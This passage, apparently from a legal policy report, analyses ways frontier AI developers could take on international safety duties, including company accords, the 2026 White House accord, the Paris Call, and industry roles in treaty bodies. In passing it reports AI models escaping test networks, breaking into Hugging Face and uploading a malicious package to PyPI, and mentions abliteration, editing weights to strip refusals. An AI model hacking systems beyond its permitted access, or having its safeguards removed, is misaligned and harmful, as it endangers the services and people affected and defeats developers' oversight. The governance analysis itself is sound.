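Canada's Supreme Court took a different view in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean workers said their government had used military conscription to force them to work at a gold mine majority-owned by Nevsun, a Vancouver company. They sued Nevsun in British Columbia for slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity.

Nevsun asked the judges to throw out the claims based on customary international law, and they refused by five votes to four. The majority held that Canadian common law automatically includes customary law, and that it was not "plain and obvious" that customary law exempts companies. The dissenting judges thought the majority was creating new liability that should come from Parliament. The American majority took a similar view six years later.

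The ruling meant only that the workers could go to trial. They never did, because the parties settled later that year on confidential terms. No Canadian court has yet ordered a company to pay damages for breaking customary international law.

The workers also relied on some of the firmest rules in international law. No comparable rule forbids a company from training a model without a licence, so *Nevsun* would do little to help someone sue a careless developer. It might help against a Canadian developer that knowingly supplied a system for running a forced-labour camp.

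### Duties for foreign investors

Companies can also take on international duties in return for the right to arbitration under investment treaties. Morocco and Nigeria signed an unusual investment treaty in 2016 that would require investors to assess environmental and social impacts, uphold human rights in the host country and avoid corruption. An investor could face civil claims in its home state if its decisions caused serious damage, injury or death in the host state. The treaty does not appear to have entered into force.

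The tribunal in *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016) had to decide whether an investor could owe human rights duties under an older treaty that did not mention them. Urbaser, a Spanish company, held shares in a business that supplied water and sewerage to part of Greater Buenos Aires. After Argentina's economic crisis, the province ended the concession, and Urbaser brought a claim. Argentina counterclaimed for about $190 million, arguing that the investors had violated people's right to water by not building the promised network.

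The arbitrators agreed to hear the counterclaim because the treaty let either side bring a dispute. They rejected the idea that companies can never have duties under international law. But they distinguished a duty not to destroy people's rights, which can apply to anyone, from a duty to provide something. The investors had agreed by contract to supply water, but the human right to water placed the duty of supply on Argentina. The counterclaim failed, and the investors received no damages either.

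The reasoning in *Urbaser* would probably support a duty on AI developers not to attack a hospital, but not a duty to run safety tests, which a treaty would have to state expressly. Investment arbitration also has a basic weakness as a way to enforce safety rules, because a government can normally bring claims against a company only as counterclaims, after the company has sued it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

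The most effective example is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, an agreement between companies and trade unions rather than a treaty. It followed the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh on 24 April 2013, which killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara, had signed the Accord with two international trade union federations. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

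The brands agreed to pay for independent inspections of their suppliers, publish the results, help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to fix hazards. If a union thought a brand was breaking its promises, it could complain to a committee on which brands and unions had equal votes. If that did not settle the matter, either side could demand binding arbitration.

Arbitration matters because courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. A union that won in The Hague could ask a court in Germany or the United States to collect the money from the brand's assets there. Because the clothing companies had signed a contract, the unions did not need to show that the companies had duties under international law.

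In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, alleging that they had not made suppliers carry out repairs in time. Both brands settled after the arbitrators ruled that the cases could proceed. One paid $2.3 million, mostly to repair more than 150 factories. The public never learned the brands' names, because the arbitrators had agreed to keep them confidential.

The Accord led to inspections of more than 1,600 factories and many repairs, but it covered only suppliers to the brands that signed. Walmart and Gap set up a separate scheme that did not give unions the same right to demand arbitration. It took a terrible accident and strong pressure from customers to get so many companies to sign the Accord.

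### What a frontier developer could sign today

| Instrument | Could a developer join today? | Who could enforce it against the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles | It can adopt them as company policy | Nobody under the Principles themselves |
| UN business and human rights treaty | No. Only states will be able to join | Domestic courts, once states have ratified it and passed laws |
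| Malabo Protocol | No | An African court, after 15 ratifications |
| Investment treaty with investor duties | No, but it can accept arbitration under one | The host state, usually by counterclaim |
| Contract like the Bangladesh Accord | Yes | The other parties, through arbitration and domestic courts |

An accord is therefore the only one of these that could let a frontier developer take on enforceable safety duties now. The United States and China already belong to the New York Convention, so an accord would not need a new treaty, and President Trump's rejection of international control would not prevent it.

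The developers would first need someone to sign with. The trade unions in the Accord represented the people in danger, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Hospital associations and the organisations behind services such as PyPI and Hugging Face would be reasonable choices, since models have already broken into or misused systems like theirs. These organisations could insist that an independent engineer check every test network before a hacking test, and that developers report any model's escape from the network within 72 hours. Arbitrators could order a developer to stop a type of test until it had fixed the problem, and should publish their rulings so that other developers can learn from them.

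Competition authorities might object to such a contract if rivals agreed to delay releasing their models, though they would have less reason to object to shared rules on test networks. A court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy, and an American agency might order a lab to keep an incident secret. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to tell the arbitrators when a government order prevents it from reporting, if the order allows that disclosure.

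A developer could also refuse to sign, or leave when the contract expired. Customers and insurers would have to make staying out expensive. For example, a hospital group could buy models only from developers in the accord, and an insurer could charge other developers more.

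## Pledges signed by governments and companies together

A joint pledge is a non-binding text that governments and companies sign together, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. Frontier developers have been much more willing to sign these pledges than contracts that an arbitrator can enforce. A developer can sign a pledge on its own behalf even if its home state refuses to join a treaty. But a company or government that ignores the pledge does not break international law.

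### Why a state's agreement with a company is not a treaty

In 1933 Iran gave the Anglo-Persian Oil Company a new concession to produce oil, after Britain had taken a dispute over the old one to the League of Nations. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, and Britain sued at the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only over disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was a treaty as well as a contract, because the two governments had used it to settle their own dispute.

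In *Anglo-Iranian Oil* (1952) the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, with the British judge, Arnold McNair, in the majority. The court called the oil concession "nothing more than a concessionary contract" between a government and a foreign company. Britain had not signed it and had no rights under it.

A contract of this kind can still be binding under domestic law. But most joint pledges are not even contracts, because the signatories do not intend to create legal obligations.

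States that sign a text alongside companies might still have made a treaty among themselves. The text's title would not matter, since the International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers were binding. But the wording would have to show that the states accepted legal duties. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is almost certainly not a treaty, because it has no clauses on ratification, entry into force or disputes, and France published it as a press release.

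A state can also bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But those statements were specific, and France intended to be bound by them. The governments' promises in the Paris Call are much vaguer.

### How a voluntary text can gain legal force

**Consumer protection.** In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by breaking a public promise. The closest precedent is Safe Harbor, a scheme that the American government and the European Commission set up in 2000. American companies could choose to follow its privacy principles when handling Europeans' data, and the FTC could treat a false claim of compliance as deception. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of breaking the principles with its social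 network Buzz. Google settled and agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years.

EU law has a similar rule. A business that tells consumers it follows a code of conduct may be misleading them when it breaks a commitment in the code, but only if that commitment is firm and verifiable. A developer's promise that it can shut down every model it hosts might qualify, but a statement that monitoring is important would not.

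When a government buys a model, it can write the developer's pledge into the contract. If the developer falsely certified to an American agency that an outside auditor had checked its controls, the United States could sue under the False Claims Act for three times what it lost.

A regulator can make a licence conditional on a company's promises. The American government did something close to this with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, since it could reimpose export restrictions if the company broke its promises.

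A court deciding whether a developer was negligent could treat a pledge as evidence of what careful developers do. The evidence would not be conclusive, partly because judges are reluctant to punish a company for promising more than the law requires. A pledge can also help show whether a government took due care, since the International Court of Justice accepts that non-binding standards help to define due diligence.

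These legal effects also give company lawyers a reason to remove firm promises from a draft.

### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, but others copied it, and Facebook blocked or removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours.

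Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. The founding signatories were 17 states, the European Commission and eight online services, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. An earlier model for a joint text was the 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which Macron had persuaded hundreds of governments, companies and other organisations to support. The Paris Call consisted of nine general principles, whereas the Christchurch Call gave governments and companies separate tasks.

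Governments promised to enforce their laws on terrorist content while respecting free expression, and to deal with the causes of extremism. Companies promised to prevent people from uploading terrorist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, report publicly on their work and review algorithms that might lead users towards such material. Both promised to develop a joint response to future attacks.

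The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which large platforms founded in 2017, runs the industry's main crisis protocol. When an attacker's video starts to spread, the forum alerts its members and governments. Members add a digital fingerprint of each version to a shared database so that other platforms can recognise copies automatically. The forum first used the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

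The response to a later attack was faster but still incomplete. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch. Twitch cut off the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began, whereas the Christchurch broadcast had lasted 17 minutes. But people watched one copy on another site more than three million times before the site removed it.

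The Call's other results are harder to measure because it created no body to audit the signatories. A consultation for the second anniversary, based largely on what signatories reported about themselves, found good progress on crisis response but a need for more work on algorithms and transparency. The OECD found that five of the 50 largest online services published reports specifically on terrorist content in 2020, and 11 did a year later. The Call may have contributed to this increase, but so may the prospect of regulation. In 2021 the EU adopted a law that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

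France and New Zealand handed the Call's coordination to a new non-profit foundation in 2024. By then its supporters included more than 50 governments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States had stayed out in 2019, citing free speech, but joined in 2021 under President Biden. It also joined the 2018 cyberspace pledge that year, so an American refusal is not necessarily permanent.

Crisis response probably worked best because the task was narrow and the companies wanted the videos gone. AI developers could copy it fairly easily. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, for example, a shared alert with the package's fingerprint could have helped other software repositories block it. An alert system would do less about sites that welcome harmful material, since they have no reason to join.

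### The Seoul commitments and who kept them

Governments began to use this method for frontier AI in 2023. That July the Biden White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies, according to the Associated Press article *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). More companies joined later, and in 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 of the companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, perhaps partly because companies are sensibly reluctant to publish their security measures.

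Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but only companies made promises. Sixteen agreed at first, including Google, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy that model.

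By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to the evaluator METR. That is a poor result for a promise to publish a document, although the 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The frameworks were also weak. Researchers at the French organisation SaferAI scored all 12 against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. Companies generally had not put a number on the risk they would accept, or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

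It can also be hard to say whether a company has broken its promise. In March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. This is understandable in a competitive market, but one developer's careless release can then lead another to weaken its own commitments.

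After the Paris summit, an opinion piece in the Deccan Herald criticized governments for not turning these voluntary commitments into requirements. California has partly done so since. Its law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small for Google, but a state official can now sue a developer for breaking a promise, which previously had no legal consequence of its own.

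### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, eight days after the Call for Control, which only governments had signed, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads or senior executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about the idea during a state dinner the week before. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

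The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
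- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The President's signature does not commit his government to anything in these four layers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to act if a company deceived its customers about the accord.

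The accord also had no deadlines at first. The White House task force that oversees it adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

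These dates make the accord easier to check than most pledges, at least in principle. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies and officials also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could therefore hire an auditor in December and give it very little work.

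Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets accounting standards, regulates those auditors and makes them liable for serious failures. The accord provides no such standards, regulation or liability.

Supporters think self-regulation is the right approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

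In a due diligence claim against the United States, the accord could be used as further evidence that the government knew of the danger, because the President signed a text that mentions models hacking into systems. It would probably do little to show that the government took precautions, because no official could enforce it.

The accord could also help private claimants. OpenAI already faces a class action over the intrusion into Hugging Face, according to Duball, but the accord is weak evidence in that case because the intrusion happened before it. If a similar accident happened in 2027, a claimant could ask why a company that had promised outside audits had not completed one.

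### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026, Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person or by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the broadest joint pledge on frontier AI so far.

Early reports gave six states and ten companies as signatories, and so did the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The latest official list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each:

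- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The Dutch list omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which appeared on the Canadian list, and gives no reason. The Dutch and French versions also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. Treaty parties would need a formal correction to settle such a difference in wording. It matters less in a pledge, unless a court later has to decide what a company promised.

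The verbs are important because the signatories commit to some things and merely "recognize" or "acknowledge" others.

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Everyone: build a common framework and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | The role of existing research networks |
| Safety standards | Everyone: ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | – |
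| Disclosure and testing | Developers: disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | – |
| Shutdown | Developers: be able to shut down models within their control | – |
| Open models | – | Developers: the risk that people remove safeguards |
| Internal governance | Developers: work on a clear structure with independent oversight | Developers: the importance of monitoring, internal testing and protection for researchers |
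| Liability | – | Governments: the need for laws that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Incidents | Everyone: share information and build early-warning systems | The value of timely reports on serious incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Governments: offer secure and confidential channels | – |

The promise of "strict compliance" with national safety standards looks the most demanding, but its effect depends on what those standards require. A developer in France must already follow the EU's AI Act, while the United States has few federal safety rules. The text also does not specify which country's authorities it means when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another. On a broad reading, OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to follow any testing rules that Britain or Japan adopts for models on its market, which would give this clause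 more potential than any other.

Developers' support for independent evaluation need only be "appropriate", "proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently gives evaluators a few days with a finished model could probably continue to do so. Seven weeks earlier, in the Call for Control, the governments had asked companies for much more than this, including mandatory testing before release.

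The promise to have shutdown mechanisms is firmer and covers models in training and internal use, which rules on released products often leave out. It would have applied to the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins. But someone has to notice a problem before shutting a model down, and Anthropic found its first cases only by reviewing old test runs. The promise also covers only models "within their control", which excludes copies that users have downloaded.

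**Open models.** The pledge mentions "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Developers only acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open models. Mistral publishes open models and Hugging Face hosts them, so these two signatories might not have signed a pledge with a firmer clause.

Suppose a signatory developer's model steals records from a Norwegian hospital in 2027. The developer has promised in general terms to share information, but the Call sets no deadline and does not specify whom the developer must tell. The signatories agreed only to recognise the value of timely incident reports and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. If Norway heard nothing for a month, it could reasonably complain, but it could not point to a specific promise the developer had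 broken.

The governments' clearest separate commitment is the channel for whistleblowers. An engineer in London could use it to warn British officials about a dangerous test, but it would help an engineer in San Francisco less because the United States has not signed and a British promise cannot protect her from an American employer. The governments also recognised a need for clearer liability law but did not promise to pass any.

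### Who stayed out

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Germany had signed the Call for Control but is not on the Dutch list for the Paris Call.

| Company | Seoul, 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
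|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three pledges. Google, Meta and xAI accepted outside audits in Washington but have not made the Paris promises on shutdown and disclosure. No Chinese developer joined either of the 2026 pledges. The Paris Call was still open to new signatories in November, and Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would at least bring the subject before both the United States and China.

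### The arguments for and against joint pledges

The French safety group CeSIA criticizes the Paris Call as too weak, Stanciuc reports. The Call sets no shared risk limits, such as a ban on releasing any model that can break into a hospital's network without human help. Each developer therefore decides for itself what is too dangerous, and a cautious company may lose customers to a bolder rival. The Call also sets no sanction for a company that breaks its word. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, makes a broader criticism of the White House accord, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

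Defenders can point out that pledges are faster to agree than treaties. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, while the Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. Developers also know best which technical measures are possible. A government that wrote a shutdown rule without them might demand something engineers could not build, or overlook models that a company uses only internally.

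A pledge can also make later legislation easier. California's rule on safety frameworks closely resembles what companies had promised in Seoul, and lawmakers could see from the published frameworks that the requirement was practical. The White House accord says it may "make sense to codify" its four layers in future.

Politicians may treat a pledge as a reason not to legislate. Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation, and he can cite the accord in reply to people who want it. This is a serious objection in the United States, the main home of frontier developers, especially since eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

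Pledges are still useful for testing rules that governments are prepared to enforce later. For example, Congress could give the companies until the end of 2027 to complete their first outside audits, and pass a law now that would make audits compulsory from 2028. Companies that kept their promises would lose little, and they would no longer have to compete with rivals that skipped the audits.

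## Companies inside treaty negotiations and international organisations

Companies can also help write binding rules, which may give them more influence than signing a pledge. Governments bring them into treaty talks and international organisations because companies understand the technology and will have to carry out much of what states agree. But the companies also stand to gain or lose money from the result.

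The table lists six forms of participation, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Example | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | UN Security Council | Speak when the Council invites it |
| Observing | Council of Europe's AI treaty talks | Attend open sessions and comment |
| Technical advice | Expert panels of the Montreal Protocol | Let employees help write the assessments governments use |
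| Paid membership | International Telecommunication Union | Draft technical standards, but not vote on treaties |
| Operating agreement | Intelsat | Invest, and vote in proportion to its stake |
| Voting | International Labour Organization | Influence a treaty vote through a national employers' delegate |

### Briefing the Security Council

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the Call for Control. Rule 39 of the Council's procedure allows it to invite "other persons" to give it information, according to the UN's record of Council practice. These guests cannot propose or vote on resolutions.

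Representatives of AI companies had addressed the UN Security Council before. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates the Council's first formal meeting on AI to July 2023, under Britain's presidency, and the second to December 2024, under the United States' presidency. Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke at the first, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, spoke at the second.

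Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the 2026 proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into in July, proposed requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions and called for wider use of open-source AI.

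Some of these ideas would help the speakers' own businesses. Hugging Face hosts open models, and OpenAI can afford compulsory tests more easily than a start-up can. But Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also asked for a shared system for reporting incidents. His support suggests the proposal has merits beyond its value to the companies.

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador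 wanted each state to decide on its own controls and wanted international talks to remain between governments.

The choice of speakers also matters, because the Council heard from three American companies and no Chinese one. The day before the meeting, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese developer would take part. But a French official's list in *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) included only Bengio and the three executives, and accounts of the meeting name the same four speakers.

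Occasional speeches are also a poor way for the UN Security Council to learn about a technical subject. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and recommends regular briefings. A new permanent body would need agreement among the five permanent members, which the center considers out of reach for now.

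### Observers and the UN's AI bodies

Observers have access to a negotiation but no power to decide anything. *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted* (De La Feld, 2024) reports that the Council's 46 members and 11 other states negotiated its AI treaty, with companies, civil society groups and academics as observers. The observers were excluded from the drafting group. This probably mattered less to a large company, which could lobby its own government, than to a small charity.

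The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to companies on similar terms. The General Assembly resolution that created it in August 2025 provides for governments and other "stakeholders" to meet once a year, but lets only governments negotiate any common position. The co-chairs publish a non-binding summary.

The same resolution set up the scientific panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Company employees can serve, though UN staff cannot, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel may describe risks and evidence but not prescribe policy, and it does not cover military AI. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

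### Industry experts and trial inspections

The Montreal Protocol gives industry experts a more regular role. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and the panel's committees advise governments on whether users could replace an ozone-depleting chemical, and how soon. Many members work for companies that make or use the chemicals or their substitutes. They serve as individuals and must declare their interests, and governments make the final decisions.

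The system worked best in the committee on halons, gases used to put out fires. Its fire-protection experts found that testing and training released a great deal of halon, and that users could recycle existing stocks for essential purposes. In 1992 governments agreed to end halon production in developed countries by the start of 1994, two years earlier than for CFCs. The committee on methyl bromide, a pesticide, had much more trouble agreeing, partly because some members worked for businesses that depended on the pesticide.

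Chemical companies also helped to design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra at which industry representatives met officials from more than 60 countries and backed a complete ban. Several governments ran trial inspections at working plants, including an American one at an Akzo factory in West Virginia. These trials helped negotiators understand which records inspectors needed and how a company could protect its secrets.

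Industry support mattered again when the US Senate voted on the Convention in April 1997. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, lobbied for ratification and warned that staying out could cost the industry $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

But industry can also help defeat a treaty. American drug companies, for example, opposed routine visits under a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol.

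Chemical companies had good reasons to cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it left their main business almost untouched and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An AI treaty would regulate frontier developers' main product, so they might resist much more. Trial inspections would still be useful. A developer could let inspectors try to confirm the size of a past training run without seeing its code, and both sides would learn where the method failed.

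### Paying members of the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms standards. A company can join one of its three sectors for an annual fee, typically 31,800 Swiss francs in the standards sector. According to the ITU, Sector Members can take part in all of a sector's activities, while the cheaper Associate membership covers a single study group.

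Under Article 3 of the ITU Constitution, each member state has one vote at conferences, sector assemblies and study groups. Sector Members have no equivalent vote, but they can submit proposals, chair meetings and help write standards. For purely technical standards, a study group tries to reach agreement without a formal vote, and two member states can block approval.

Most ITU standards are voluntary, but the Radio Regulations are a binding treaty. Only states vote at the conferences that produce them, though companies attend, often as part of a national delegation.

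A company can have considerable influence in an international organisation without a vote, by deciding what its working groups discuss and supplying most of their engineers. In 2019 Huawei proposed that the ITU begin work on "New IP", a replacement for some of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and many internet engineers objected, and the proposal stalled. It might have gone further if the subject had attracted less attention or the opponents had been less expert.

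The ITU's arrangement would suit narrow tasks, such as agreeing on a common format for AI incident reports. It would be riskier for deciding which models are too dangerous to release, because Google could send ten specialists to a working group where most countries had none.

### How Comsat joined Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964, gave a private company far more power. Its members jointly owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. Governments signed one agreement, and either they or the telecoms bodies they chose could sign a second, commercial agreement. The United States chose Comsat, the private company Congress had authorised in 1962 to run the country's satellite communications.

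Comsat had private shareholders. An early employee recalls in the COMSAT Oral History Project's *Interview with Carl Reber* (1984) that Comsat had just issued ten million shares at $20 each when he arrived in July 1964. But unlike in an ordinary private company, the President appointed three of its directors and the State Department could instruct it on foreign policy.

Comsat began with 61 per cent of the investment. Each signatory had votes equal to its investment quota, according to the text in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library. Comsat could therefore win an ordinary vote alone, but the governing committee could not meet without some of the other signatories.

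Under the text published by the FCDO (1966), decisions on budgets, charges and the choice of satellites needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. Comsat held 61, so a budget needed 73.5. Comsat and Britain together had 69.4, so they also needed a country such as France, with 6.1. The other members together had only 39 votes and could not pass anything without Comsat.

Comsat also managed the system. It signed contracts on Intelsat's behalf for ground facilities in Italy and Australia and for the Intelsat IV satellites, according to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Other governments disliked having one member's company run an organisation they all partly owned.

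The permanent agreement of 1971 reduced this power by capping any one member's share of the votes on the board at 40 per cent, creating an assembly in which each state had one vote, and providing for international staff to replace Comsat as manager. It kept the choice between a government and a designated entity, which could be "public or private" (quoted from the copy on e-archiv.li).

Researchers at Forethought, a British institute, suggested Intelsat in 2025 as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. Its voting rules could help get the United States to join, since the largest investor gets the most votes. But Comsat, the company Washington designated to take part in Intelsat, was the only American company in its field at the time. If Washington designated OpenAI for an AI project, Google and Anthropic would object that a rival had gained public money and privileged access.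 A new company owned by several developers might be fairer, though competition authorities would have to watch it closely.

Votes based on investment are also a bad way to make safety rules, because the developer with the largest stake would have the most say over the tests its own models had to pass.

### Employers' votes at the ILO

The International Labour Organization goes furthest by giving employers' representatives a vote on the text of treaties. Under Article 3 of the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations.

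Each delegate votes individually, so an American employers' delegate can vote against the American government. Adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 member states sent full delegations and everyone voted, blocking a convention would take 250 of the 748 votes. The 187 employers' delegates would need 63 other delegates to vote with them.

Employers also have influence after a treaty comes into force. They hold a quarter of the seats on the ILO's Governing Body, and under Article 24 their associations can complain that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. In 2012 the employers' group disputed that an ILO convention protects the right to strike, and this prevented a conference committee from examining any country's record that year. In 2023 the Governing Body referred the question of whether the convention protects that right to the International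 Court of Justice.

Under Article 20, a convention binds only the states that ratify it, so employers help to make rules without accepting any international duty themselves.

This system works partly because employers and workers check each other. Under Article 4, if a government names an employers' delegate but no workers' delegate, the employers' delegate may speak but not vote. An AI body could copy this rule by letting a country's developers vote only if the country had also appointed someone to represent the people AI might harm.

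It would be hard to decide who that should be, because hospitals, software users and office workers do not belong to one organisation. Most countries also have no frontier developer, so their industry delegates would probably come from businesses that buy or resell American and Chinese models. The few companies that develop those models could then have indirect influence over scores of votes.

### Why the tobacco treaty keeps the industry at a distance

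By contrast, Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention requires parties to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Internal company documents had shown that tobacco firms spent years trying to weaken the organisation's work.

The 2008 guidelines for the WHO's tobacco control treaty describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. They advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to do so openly, and to keep company employees off their delegations to the treaty's meetings. The treaty's parties applied the same caution to Interpol, refusing to make it an observer after it had accepted €15 million from Philip Morris.

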